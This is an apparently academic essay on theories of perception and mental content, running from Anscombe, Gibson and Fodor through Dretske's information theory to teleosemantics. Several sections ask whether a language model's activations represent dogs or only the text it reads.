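Elizabeth Anscombe, in a 1965 paper on the intentionality of sensation, compared seeing with aiming. A hunter aims at a dark patch in the leaves, which he takes for a stag, and shoots his father. In one sense he aimed at a stag, although there was no stag, and in another he aimed at his father, although he didn't intend to. Verbs of perception have both uses. Someone squinting at a lamp may say that they see rays shooting out of it, and we don't take this to mean that the rays exist. Anscombe thought that sense-datum theorists had noticed this use of "see" but wrongly supposed that the rays must exist somewhere, and that Austin and his allies had overlooked the use altogether.

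Later philosophers developed this into a theory of what experience is. According to the intentional theory, a perceptual experience represents the world as being a certain way and, like a belief, can be wrong. When a straight pencil in a glass of water looks bent, the experience represents a bent pencil. Nothing has to be bent for this to happen, just as the Tooth Fairy doesn't have to exist for a child to believe that she came last night. The theory therefore denies the Phenomenal Principle and the claim that every experience presents us with some particular thing that exists. But it accepts that a perception and a matching hallucination are the same kind of experience. They share a content, which is true of the scene for the perception and false for the hallucination.

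Gilbert Harman gave a well-known defence of the theory in 1990. He argued that someone who hallucinates is in a similar position to Ponce de León, who was looking for the Fountain of Youth. The fountain does not exist, but Ponce de León was not looking for an idea in his own mind, which he already had. Harman also described Eloise, who is looking at a tree. All the colours she experiences seem to her to belong to the tree and its surroundings. If she tries to attend to the experience itself, she finds only more features of the tree.

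The main difficulty is that experiences seem to differ in ways that their contents don't explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Christopher Peacocke's argument for this, in which two trucks are ahead of you on a motorway, one close and one near the horizon. You see them as the same size, yet in a sense the nearer one looks bigger, because it fills more of your visual field. Peacocke concluded that experience has sensational properties as well as content. Intentionalists usually answer that the content is richer than he allowed. On their view, your experience represents the trucks as equal in size and also represents the nearer one as taking up a wider angle from where you are. Both are matters of fact about the trucks and your position, and the experience could be wrong about either. This explains the truck example, but it doesn't show that content can account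 for every difference in what experience is like.

A related dispute is whether a perceiver needs concepts for everything an experience represents. Someone looking at an old pair of brown corduroy trousers sees more shades than they have names or concepts for, and many animals seem to perceive things while having few concepts or none. Some intentionalists infer that perception has non-conceptual content, which can be accurate or inaccurate but is not yet something the perceiver could judge. John McDowell replied that a person who sees a shade can think of it as "that shade" and so has a concept of it, but this does little to answer the argument about animals.

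Even if the intentional theory removes sense-data, it may not bring us into contact with objects. Brown argues that Bermúdez could explain illusions and hallucinations by adding non-conceptual content to his theory, but that this would bring back a veil of perception. Disjunctivists similarly object that if your experience of a green tin could have been exactly the same with no tin there, it is hard to see how the tin's own colour could be part of what you are conscious of.

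### Disjunctivism

Disjunctivists deny that experiences we cannot tell apart must be of the same basic kind. The name comes from the "either/or" sentences that J. M. Hinton used in the 1960s. Someone who seems to see a flash of light can say, "Either I see a flash of light, or I have an illusion of one". Hinton denied that this sentence must be true because of some further experience, as of a flash, that occurs in both cases.

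On this view, when you see a green tin, the tin is part of your perceptual state. You could not be in that state without it, any more than you could shake hands with someone who wasn't there. A person hallucinating a green tin is in a different state that seems the same. Disjunctivists, who hold this view, accept that we can be mistaken about our own minds, since someone hallucinating may sincerely believe they are seeing something. McDowell uses the view to explain how perception can give us facts about the world, not merely appearances that would be the same if the world were different. M. G. F. Martin is more concerned with what experience is, and with preserving the ordinary idea that the tin and its colour are present to us.

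The main objection to disjunctivism is that it allows people with identical brains to have different experiences, which many philosophers think is impossible. If a scientist made the tin vanish and at the same moment stimulated your brain exactly as the tin would have, you would notice nothing, but disjunctivists must say that your perceptual state had completely changed.

One answer is that other mental states depend on more than the brain. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. When a man on Earth and his exact double on the other planet think about the liquid in puddles, the man is thinking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. If this is right, what someone thinks about depends partly on their surroundings. It does not follow that what their experience is like also depends on their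 surroundings, and many who accept Putnam's conclusion about thoughts reject the parallel claim about experience.

A more detailed form of the objection runs as follows:

1. With no tin present, a certain brain state is enough to produce the experience involved in hallucinating a tin.
2. The same brain state occurs when someone sees a tin.
3. If it is enough to produce that experience in the first case, it is enough in the second.
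4. So someone who sees a tin also has the experience involved in hallucinating one.

Disjunctivists then have to explain what the tin contributes, since the experience in step 4 seems enough to explain how things look and why the person reaches out. Martin answered that the relevant kind of hallucination consists only in the person's being unable to tell it, by reflection, from seeing a tin. Seeing a tin trivially has this feature too, so he can accept step 4. But the feature explains why someone reaches out only because seeing a tin would explain it, so the explanation still depends on the case in which there is a tin. Critics find it hard to believe that there is nothing more to say about a vivid hallucination, as Martin's answer requires.

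### Sellars on what a sensation could justify

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars attacked the claim that knowledge of sense-data supports the rest of what we know. He argued that sense-datum theorists were committed to three statements which cannot all be true:

1. If someone senses a red sense-datum, they thereby know, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense a sense-datum.
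3. People do have to learn before they can know that a thing is red.

The first two statements together imply that we can know that something is red without having learned anything, which contradicts the third. Theorists who give up the first can still treat sensing as something babies do, but a sensation that is not knowledge of anything cannot be a reason for a belief. If they give up the second, sensing requires training, so it cannot be the starting point for all training. Sellars thought the third too plausible to abandon, because knowing that something is red means classifying it, and the ability to classify it correctly requires knowing many other things.

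Sellars illustrated this with John, who sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric light. A tie that John calls green turns out in daylight to be blue. He learns to say indoors that it "looks green", meaning that he is inclined to call it green but is holding back. If that is what "looks" means, we have to be able to say that a tie is green before we can say that it merely looks green, so we cannot first learn how things look and then build up to how they are.

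Sellars held that a person's report "This is green" expresses knowledge only if they also know that such reports reliably indicate green things. This requirement seems too strong, because the person could apparently learn of that reliability only from earlier reports, which would have needed the same support. Sellars answered that the earlier reports need not have been knowledge when the person made them. An adult can remember saying "green" in front of green things as a child and now treat this as evidence that such reports are reliable, though the child did not know that they were.

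If sensations only cause beliefs and never justify them, it is also unclear how the world constrains our beliefs. McDowell answers that experience already has conceptual content, so seeing that the tie is blue can itself be a reason to believe it. Sellars accepted that we have sensory states and thought we need to posit them to explain why a tie can look green when it isn't. His argument therefore does not refute a theory such as Helmholtz's, in which sensations guide the brain without the perceiver knowing anything about them.

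### Gibson on what light specifies

Gibson thought psychologists had concluded that perception requires inference because they had described poorly what reaches the eye. They had started from a retinal image at one instant, made up of points of light. A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same shape in such an image, so the brain seems to need memory and reasoning to choose between them. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), Gibson started instead from the light that reaches an animal from all directions as it moves around. He counted the turning head and walking body, along with the eyes, as parts of the visual system.

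Light from a pebbled beach has a texture that becomes finer with distance, at a rate that depends on the slope of the ground. Movement produces further patterns. The whole pattern of light flows outward from the point you are heading for when you walk forward, and inward when you walk backward. In *How direct is visual perception?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) describe an experiment Gibson valued, in which George Kaplan progressively wiped out part of a random texture along a line. People saw the edge of a surface, with another surface behind it.

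The psychologist David Lee found that the angle an approaching object takes up at the eye can be used to tell how soon it will arrive. Suppose a ball of width S is at distance Z and is coming straight towards your eye at a constant speed v. For small angles, it takes up an angle of roughly θ = S/Z, which grows at the rate S × v/Z². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels S and leaves Z/v, the time left before the ball arrives. If the angle is two degrees and is growing by half a degree per second, the ball will arrive in about four seconds. An animal that responds to this ratio does not have to work out the ball's size, distance or speed.

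Gibson said that such patterns specify the layout of surfaces, and that an animal perceives the layout by "picking up" this information. William Mace sums up this view as saying that perception is direct in the sense that neither images nor representations come between the perceiver and the environment. Gibson held that animals also perceive affordances, his term for the possibilities for action that things offer a particular animal, such as eating or hiding.

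### How registering light becomes perceiving a surface

Fodor and Pylyshyn began their reply to Gibson by pointing out how easily his theory becomes empty. All shoes have the property of being shoes, so we could say people recognise shoes by picking up that property. The art historian Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking, and we could say he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Neither statement explains anything, so Gibson needs to limit what an animal can pick up.

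They proposed separating light from layout, which normally go together, to see which one makes a difference. A hologram reproduces the light from an object without the object, and people seem to see the object. If we turn out the lamp, the object remains but the light doesn't, and people see nothing. The visual system therefore detects properties of the light. Gibson accepted that an animal picks up light to perceive surfaces, so he still has to explain how the animal gets from the light to the surfaces.

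Gibson's answer was that the light contains information about the layout. But as he defined it, information is only correlation, like that between tree rings and a tree's age. A detector in the eye can respond to the frequency of light, but not to the fact that this frequency usually comes from surfaces of a certain colour. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that an animal can use the correlation only if it somehow takes the light as a sign of the surface. A bird may fly into a window even though a person could see the glass from the same light. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this step was an inference from the light to the layout, using knowledge of how the two are correlated, and that nobody had suggested an alternative.

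Perception also often goes beyond the stimulus. In an experiment, Richard Warren played listeners a recording of a word in which he had replaced one speech sound with a cough. They heard the complete word with a cough in the background. The same cough helps to produce a *t* in "de–ermine" and a *k* in "es–ape". Gibson tended to reply that a richer sample would remove such mistakes, as slowing the tape down does here. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this does not explain what people heard the first time.

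Fodor and Pylyshyn's last objection concerns the difference between seeing something and seeing it as something. Smith is lost at sea when the clouds part and he sees the Pole Star. He can steer home if he sees it as the Pole Star, but he is still lost if he takes it for a firefly, even though the same light reaches his eyes in either case. Correlation cannot capture this difference, because whatever is correlated with the Pole Star is also correlated with a certain ball of hot gas, whether or not Smith knows that they are the same thing. They thought we have to explain the difference by how Smith mentally represents the star.

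Still, they conceded to Gibson that reasoning alone cannot settle which properties of light the visual system detects, and that these may include patterns extended over space and time. A speedometer, for example, responds to a rate of change without storing the car's earlier positions. But they did not accept that detecting such a pattern is the same as perceiving a surface, even if the pattern correlates perfectly with the surface.

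### The ecological reply

Turvey, Shaw, Reed and Mace replied in the same journal that year, saying that they and their critics were studying different things. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that the man on the white horse is the Lone Ranger. Gibson's followers wanted to explain how animals run, grasp and keep their balance. Someone writing at a desk constantly adjusts their posture to the chair, the desk and the pen, mostly without forming a judgement about any of them. The four authors accepted that people make inferences, but did not count inference as perception.

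They also held that information requires a law of nature and not just a correlation. On their view, a pattern of light specifies a surface because a law connects the two. They adopted Fred Dretske's account, on which laws relate properties rather than sets of things. For example, it is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. If kimberlite mines produced all diamonds and nothing else, everything from those mines would have that refractive index, but this would not be a law. A law can therefore single out one of two properties that always occur together, which a correlation cannot do.

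Their main example is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs the nearest plant stem as the tide comes in. They supposed that one law connects a property of the light with the presence of an upright, opaque surface of a certain height and width, and that a second law connects such a surface with being climbable for a snail of that size. If both laws hold, the light specifies that something is climbable, and the snail can perceive this without relying on a premise about stems.

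They then turned the objection against their critics. To infer that there is a stem, a snail would need the hypothesis that there are stems, and some way of representing them. If it got these by inference, it would need still earlier hypotheses. They concluded that inferential theories assume intelligence that they can never explain. This argument is less damaging than they thought, because natural selection could leave snails with a working rule that no snail ever inferred. Their critics would then have to explain what makes the rule a representation.

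The reply to the problem of error is rather like Austin's point that a stick in water looks the way a straight stick in water should look. In an experiment by Lishman and Lee, people walked forward in a room whose walls and ceiling moved the same way but faster, and they felt they were moving backward. Turvey and his colleagues denied that the walkers had drawn a false conclusion from the flow of light. In their view, registering that flow and taking oneself to be moving backward are the same state described in two ways. Favela and Chemero (2016) also hold that the problem of illusion disappears once we describe perception as an animal's engagement with the possibilities for action in its environment.

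Something seems to have gone wrong here, because the people in the room were walking forward. Sharks raise the same problem. They find flatfish buried in sand by detecting the weak electric fields that the fish produce, and Adrianus Kalmijn showed that they also attack electrodes giving off a similar field. Defenders of the ecological view can reply that the law connecting such fields with food holds only in the shark's normal surroundings, and the four authors did argue that laws need not hold everywhere. But a law that fails whenever someone buries an electrode is hard to distinguish from a reliable local correlation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn said that such correlations were all Gibson had.

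### What the dispute leaves open

Even if perception involves inference, it may still be direct in the philosophers' sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn used "direct" to mean only "not inferred", and they noted that a theory based on inference is compatible with realism about what we perceive. If your brain infers the slope of a beach from the texture of the light, it does not follow that you see the light and then the beach. Direct realists can therefore accept Helmholtz's unconscious inferences, as long as these are part of how we see objects and don't require us to see something else first.

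Neither side explained what makes a perceptual state about the surface rather than the light. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the state represents the surface, and hoped that its role in causing other states and behaviour would one day explain how. They admitted that this was so far "a pious hope", though they thought Gibson's approach was a dead end. Turvey and his colleagues relied on laws and successful action. A shark biting an electrode has made a mistake if its state is about food, but not if it is about an electric field of a certain shape. Both descriptions fit the law and the shark's behaviour, so something else would have to decide between them.

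## Content from information and causes

The internal state that triggers a shark's bite occurs near flatfish, but also near electrodes that give off a similar electric field. Some philosophers have tried to work out what such a state is about using only facts about when it occurs and what causes it. On an informational theory, a state is about whatever it carries information about, and on a causal theory, it is about whatever causes it. Neither theory needs an interpreter, because fire caused smoke before anyone read smoke as a sign of fire. Both could apply to a neural network, whose activations have causes and correlate with things in the world, as a shark's nerve signals do.

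### Dretske's definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of a book he had published two years earlier, defined information as follows:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and the receiver's background knowledge k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading makes this certain and the driver's prior knowledge did not. Information therefore cannot be false. If the tank is empty, no reading carries the information that it contains petrol.

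Dretske also required a lawful connection, as Gibson's defenders did. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about a room across town that happens to be equally warm. Even when two properties always occur together, a law can involve only one of them, so a signal can carry information about that one alone. Dretske saw a trace of intentionality in this, since a person can believe that a ball is round without believing that it is plastic, even if every ball they meet is both.

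Dretske gave three reasons for demanding certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Information would also be lost in copying. If a copy makes it 91% likely that the original had a certain form, and the original makes it 91% likely that there was a fire, the copy may make a fire only about 83% likely. Dretske thought that a perfect copy must pass on whatever information the original carries, and called this the xerox principle. He also wanted information to be enough for knowledge, and you cannot know that you have drawn a red ball just because 94 of the 100 balls in the bag are red.

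No instrument makes anything certain if we count every way it could conceivably fail. Dretske replied that we always measure information against "channel conditions", which we treat as fixed. An engineer reading a voltmeter, for example, assumes that the spring inside will keep its stiffness.

### Information by degrees

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that Dretske's condition holds only in the simplest cases. A Geiger counter misses some particles and clicks for others that are not there, but it would be absurd to say that its clicks carry no information. Suppes also thought that losing some information with each copy is exactly what we should expect. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, gives the example of a doorbell that children sometimes ring before running away. He proposes a weaker definition, on which a signal carries information about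 a condition if it changes the condition's probability:

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

A doorbell carries information about visitors because, given background data d, a visitor is more likely once it has rung. Nobody needs to know d for this to be true.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication (1948) provides a way to measure how much information one thing carries about another. It starts from entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a variable X:

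H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the throw of a fair die has about 2.6 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. It is also the same in both directions, so a tree's rings carry as much information about its age as its age does about its rings.

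Dretske pointed out that an average amount of information is not a content. The news that your grandmother has had a stroke may contain as many bits as the news that your daughter is getting married, though their contents differ. At most, mutual information can help us choose among candidate contents, for instance by picking the one a state carries the most information about.

### The disjunction problem

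If Karl's word "Hund" meant whatever he was willing to apply it to, he could not misapply it. A theory of internal states based on Dretske's definition has the same problem. If horses on dark nights also trigger someone's "dog" state, the state makes it certain only that there is a dog or a horse at night. If that is what the state is about, it is correct even when a horse triggers it. Any further trigger becomes part of its content in the same way, so the state can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem.

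Replacing certainty with high probability does not help, because, given the state, "a dog or a horse at night" is always at least as probable as "a dog". A theory can do better by reversing the probability and choosing the candidate that makes the state most likely. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) does this, but only for states that stand for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. It holds that such a state refers to the kind whose members trigger it most efficiently. If dogs trigger the state in 90 of 100 encounters and horses in 5 of 200, it refers to dogs. "Horse on a dark night" might score as well as "dog", but the theory excludes it because it is not a natural kind.

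Dretske answered that a state gets its content while its owner is learning. A child learns to recognise dogs from good examples in good light, with someone to correct mistakes. During this period, a state in the child comes to occur only when there is a dog, and so acquires the role of carrying the information that a dog is there. If a horse triggers it later, the state is not performing its role, and the child has a false belief.

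The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two of Fodor's objections to the idea that a state's content is fixed during learning. The first is that learning has no clear end, because children alternate between using a word correctly and incorrectly for a long time. This objection is weaker against a neural network, because engineers can say exactly when they stopped adjusting its weights. The second applies to both children and networks. If a child learning "dog" had seen a horse on a dark night during the lessons, the horse would have triggered the same state. So "dog or horse at night" fits the lessons just as well as "dog" does. The teacher's intention to teach "dog" could settle which one the child learned, but then the state would get its content from something that already has content.

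### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory does not depend on how the state came about. He thought that horses trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, and not the other way round. If dogs stopped triggering it, nobody would mistake a horse for a dog, so horses would stop too. If horses stopped triggering it, perhaps because people's night vision improved, dogs would carry on as before. In general, a state is about dogs if:

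1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, while dogs do not depend on these other causes in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because food had made them salivate earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

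Fodor's theory deals well with horses mistaken for dogs, and also with a trigger that involves no mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may put someone in the "dog" state without making them believe anything false. The question has this effect only because dogs do, so on this theory the state is not about the question.

Other causes fit the theory less well. A surgeon's electrode could presumably excite the same neurons even if dogs did not, which violates the second condition. The theory also has trouble with things that people cannot tell apart, such as jadeite and nephrite before chemists could distinguish them. If either mineral stopped triggering a person's "jade" state, the other would stop too. Each mineral's effect therefore depends on the other's, and the theory assigns the state no content.

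It is also unclear why the dependence exists. The natural explanation is that the state means "dog" and the person mistakes the horse for a dog, but this assumes the content that the theory is meant to explain. One could also say that a horse in poor light triggers the state because it looks like a dog. That explanation is purely physical, but it implies that both animals trigger the state through their appearance, which suggests that the state is about the appearance.

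Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs always produce one pattern on the retina, and that this pattern triggers the state. If dogs changed colour, they would no longer trigger the state, but the old pattern still would. If the pattern stopped triggering the state, dogs would stop too. Dogs' ability to trigger the state therefore depends on the pattern's ability to do so, and Fodor's conditions make the state about the pattern. If dogs produce many patterns, their ability to trigger the state doesn't depend on any single pattern, since they could still trigger it through the others. But the patterns' ability to trigger the state doesn't depend on dogs either, because each pattern would trigger it without them. Fodor gave two reasons for thinking his theory avoids such contents, and *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa 1997) disputes both.

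### Why information favours the signal

The distality problem is how to decide whether a state represents the object or the signal from it. The problem arises even if horses never trigger the dog state. Dretske's learning period doesn't solve it, because whenever the child saw a dog during that period, a dog-like pattern also reached the child's eyes.

A small calculation shows how information bears on what an internal state represents. Suppose that a dog is present half the time. The system receives a signal that is dog-like 90% of the time when a dog is present and 10% of the time when one is not. The internal state matches the signal 95% of the time, where matching means being on when the signal is dog-like and off when it is not. The state depends on the dog only through the signal.

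The state matches the dog's presence if both links work or if both fail, so the probability of a match is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. With two equally likely values and a probability q of matching, the mutual information is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This gives the state about 0.71 bits of information about the signal (q = 0.95) and about 0.42 bits about the dog (q = 0.86). The state carries less information about the dog because it usually repeats the signal's errors. For example, if a bush produces a dog-like signal, the state is probably on.

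The result holds for any numbers. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states that if an object O affects a state R only through a signal S, then

I(O; R) ≤ I(S; R).

Once we know the signal (S), the object (O) provides no further information about the state (R), so I(S; R) = I(O; R) + I(S; R | O). The last term is the information that the signal provides about the state once we already know the object. It can't be negative, so the state never carries more information about the object than about the signal, and it carries equal amounts only when that term is zero. Therefore, if a state is about whatever it carries the most information about, it is never about the dog rather than the whole signal.

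Other theories that use probabilities have more trouble avoiding this problem. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested eight theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some allow a state to be about a dog rather than about a dog or a fox, and some allow it to be about a dog rather than a retinal pattern, but none allows both. Roche and Sober found a more contrived measure that passes both tests, but it fails once they require that each animal make the state more likely, as happens in ordinary cases of confusion.

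### The reply from constancy

A dog produces different patterns on the retina when seen from the front, from the side, at a distance or in the shade. If all of these patterns produce the same state, the state may track the dog much better than it tracks any one pattern. Psychologists call this constancy. Dretske noted that the many sensory inputs behind one belief may share no physical property, only the information they carry. Helmholtz made a similar point about the berry, which stays where it is while the pattern of light changes.

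To add constancy to the calculation, suppose there are ten equally common dog-like patterns and ten other equally common patterns, and that the state responds the same way to all ten dog-like ones. The other numbers stay the same.

| Candidate content | Information the state carries about it | Probability of the candidate, given that the state is on | Probability that the state is on, given the candidate |
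|---|---|---|---|
| One particular dog-like pattern | 0.04 bits | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| A dog | 0.42 bits | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| One or another of the ten dog-like patterns | 0.71 bits | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The state carries about ten times as much information about the dog as about any one pattern. This is a good reason to deny that the state represents a particular pattern, at least if we judge by mutual information or by what is probable when the state is active. If we instead choose the candidate that makes the state most likely, even a single pattern ranks above the dog.

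The last row is more damaging. Roche and Sober answer that the dog may be more probable than each retinal pattern but less probable than the disjunction of them all. Constancy removes the individual patterns as rivals to the dog, but not the whole set. The inequality guarantees that the state carries at least as much information about that set as about the dog.

The inequality also holds when memory is involved, as long as we count earlier light as part of the signal. If someone saw a dog go behind a wall, their present state may carry more information about the dog than about the light now reaching their eyes, but not more than about the earlier and present light together.

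A defender could refuse to count a list of ten patterns as a candidate for what the state represents. The patterns seem to belong together only because dogs produce them, while dogs have much in common besides their effects on the eye. This is plausible, and Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this restriction may be the only way for his theory to exclude sensory patterns, since a dog can trigger the state only by producing one. But then the restriction, rather than the amount of information, determines what the state represents. The restriction also needs its own justification, because some states, such as those early in the visual system, may represent features of the image.

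One reason for choosing the dog as the content is that contents should help to explain behaviour. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, observes that explaining behaviour by content connects a brain state with features of the surroundings that an animal reacts to and then acts on. If someone whistles and holds out a biscuit, knowing that their state is about a dog helps to explain this much more than knowing which patterns might have produced the state. I think this is the best reason, but it depends on what the state helps the person to do, which is where theories that appeal to functions start.

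### Dogs, words and tokens

For a language model that receives only text, the signal is the sequence of tokens. Once training has fixed the weights, the tokens normally determine the activations completely, so no uncertainty about the activations remains once the tokens are known. The information that an activation pattern carries about the tokens therefore equals the pattern's own entropy. Nothing can carry more information about the pattern than the tokens do, and an object in the world, such as a dog, will almost always carry less.

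Text has its own kind of constancy, in which the same internal pattern occurs for "dog", "puppy", the French "chien", and passages about dogs that contain no word for them. Such a pattern carries little information about any one word, so it would be a mistake to say that it represents the token "dog". But it carries at least as much information about the whole class of passages that produce it as it does about dogs.

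The reply from constancy is weaker for text than for vision. Different views of a dog usually have a dog as their common source, but different passages about dogs may have only the topic in common. The pattern could occur for a novel, a joke, or the sentence "There was no dog at the fence". It could also occur for Karl's letter, though the animal he saw was a fox. All of these texts are about dogs, but no dog need have been present. So a pattern that is constant across wordings may track the topic of dogs very well but their presence badly.

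How much information a model's internal states carry about objects depends on where its text comes from. Suppose that a model processes only the admission records of an animal shelter whose staff are careful and honest. If a pattern in the model occurs when and only when a record reports the arrival of a dog, the pattern carries a good deal of information about dogs. By Dretske's standard, it might even make it certain that a dog arrived, if we treat the staff's honesty as a channel condition. Text can therefore carry information about objects, although the pattern would carry at least as much about the records.

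Fodor's theory gives a less favourable result. If everyone began to write "blick" instead of "dog" tomorrow and nobody retrained the model, new dogs would mostly stop triggering the pattern, but the token "dog" would still trigger it. If the model stopped responding to such words, dogs could not trigger the pattern at all. Dogs therefore depend on words to do so, as they depended on retinal patterns in the earlier case. The word has its effect on the model because people used it for dogs, but Fodor's third condition excludes such historical facts.

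Rupert's theory has a similar difficulty even with people. A child who has seldom met a pig may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Rupert's theory, the child's "pig" state might then refer to the question. A text-only model is normally in this position with dogs, because most dogs are never mentioned in the text it processes, and those that are can affect it only through words.

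Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same problems for claims that large models are coming to represent a single underlying reality. The evidence for these claims is that different models develop similar patterns of activation. They reply that covariance does not determine what a pattern represents. Two models might both have a pattern that occurs for every passage about dogs, whether the pattern represents dogs or the passages themselves.

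## Content from what a state was selected to do

A frog's brain enters a certain state when an insect flies past, and the frog snaps. The state carries more information about the light reaching the frog's eye than about the insect. But frogs have the state today because it helped their ancestors catch and eat insects. Teleosemantics is a family of theories according to which this kind of history determines what a state is about. They hold that a state's content depends on its purpose, which depends on why the system acquired or kept the state.

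### From functions to content

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. The usual explanation is that there are hearts today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, while the noise did nothing for them. The philosopher Larry Wright turned this into a general formula in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in roughly these words:

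The function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it results in Z.

The formula counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip results in the current and persists because of it, but conducting electricity is not the grip's function. The formula also seems unable to account for malfunction, since a stopped heart does not result in any pumping. Most later theorists therefore say that a thing's function is whatever selection favoured things of its type for doing. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping is how earlier hearts helped their owners survive.

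The frog shows how a theory can get from functions to content:

1. When something small and dark moves across a frog's view, its brain enters a certain state, and the frog snaps at that place.
2. Earlier frogs with this mechanism caught food and left more offspring, which is why frogs have the mechanism now.
3. Snapping fed those frogs only when there was food at the place.
4. So the state represents that there is food at the place.

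The frog will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. The condition in step 3 does not hold in that case, so the state is in error. Pellets are not part of the state's content because swallowing them never helped any frog to reproduce, whereas a purely informational theory has trouble excluding horses on dark nights from a state's content.

A state can even be wrong most of the time. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, uses the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when alarmed and make other beavers dive. Suppose a predator is present at only one slap in ten, a beaver loses one unit of feeding time by diving, and ignoring a real predator does as much harm as losing 100 units. A beaver that dives at every slap loses 1 unit each time, while one that ignores every slap loses the equivalent of 10 on average. Selection will therefore favour beavers that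 dive, even though nine alarms in ten are false. The slap still means danger, because danger made diving worthwhile. Theories that require a state to make its content probable have trouble with such cases.

### Food, or something small and dark

Every insect that fed a frog was also small, dark and moving, and cast a small moving shadow on the frog's retina. Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish between these descriptions. If nearly all the small dark things in a pond are insects, a mechanism for catching insects and a mechanism for catching small dark things will feed frogs equally well. Teleosemanticists answer differently depending on which part of the frog's history they consider.

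Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers. In the frog, these are the mechanisms that aim the tongue and swallow what it catches. In the past, they did their job only when they caught food. The insect's colour contributed nothing to this, and the shadow on the frog's retina was not what fed it. So the state is about frog food, which is an object in the world beyond the sensory signal.

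Critics object that this can make a state's content too remote from what the creature perceives. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, some of which acquire a mechanism that responds to red. They like red, so they climb a hill each dawn to see the sunrise. The mechanism spreads because the climb keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends a kimu uphill apparently means that there are no snorfs there, even though a kimu would not recognise a snorf if it met one. A defender can accept this result, since a simple creature need not understand its own states, but then the state's content is a poor guide to what the kimu can see.

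In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state, and asks what that system has the function of responding to. She relies on experiments by the neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who moved strips of cardboard in front of toads. The toads hunted a strip that moved lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignored one that moved crosswise. The toad's visual system responds to size, shape and motion, but not to nutritional value. Neander concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a healthy toad that snaps at an inedible pellet has made no perceptual mistake. Perceptual mistakes occur when the system malfunctions, as when a toad with a particular brain injury tries to catch things much too large for it.

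Neander still has to explain why the toad's state represents the moving thing and not the light on its retina. She answers that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round. She also requires that the represented property help to cause the state. Being nutritious does not, so the state does not represent the thing as food, even if toads respond to small moving things as a means of getting food.

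Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that past success has stabilised. Evolution, an organism's own survival or learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome, and Shea also allows for deliberate design. A state represents the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system produces the outcome. For the frog, the outcome is catching food, so the content is presumably something like "food at that place".

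| Theory | What fixes the content | What the frog's state is about | Whether a pellet makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | What the systems using the state needed in order to succeed | Food | Yes |
| Neander | What the system producing the state has the function of responding to | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | What explains success at a task | Probably food at a certain place | Yes |

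The choice partly depends on what we want to explain. The content Neander assigns helps explain how a toad picks out its target, and the content Millikan assigns helps explain why picking out such targets has kept toads alive. But the choice affects when a state counts as mistaken, so we cannot choose for convenience and still claim that content is a fact about the animal.

Shea's account is the easiest to apply to a neural network, because feedback during training can supply the history it requires. Training does not look much like natural selection, since an algorithm repeatedly adjusts one set of weights and no population of networks competes to reproduce. A proposal by Justin Garson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could cover this case. He thinks that keeping some things and not others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. In a network, training keeps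 the weights that produce an activation pattern, not the pattern itself.

### Swampman and his machine counterpart

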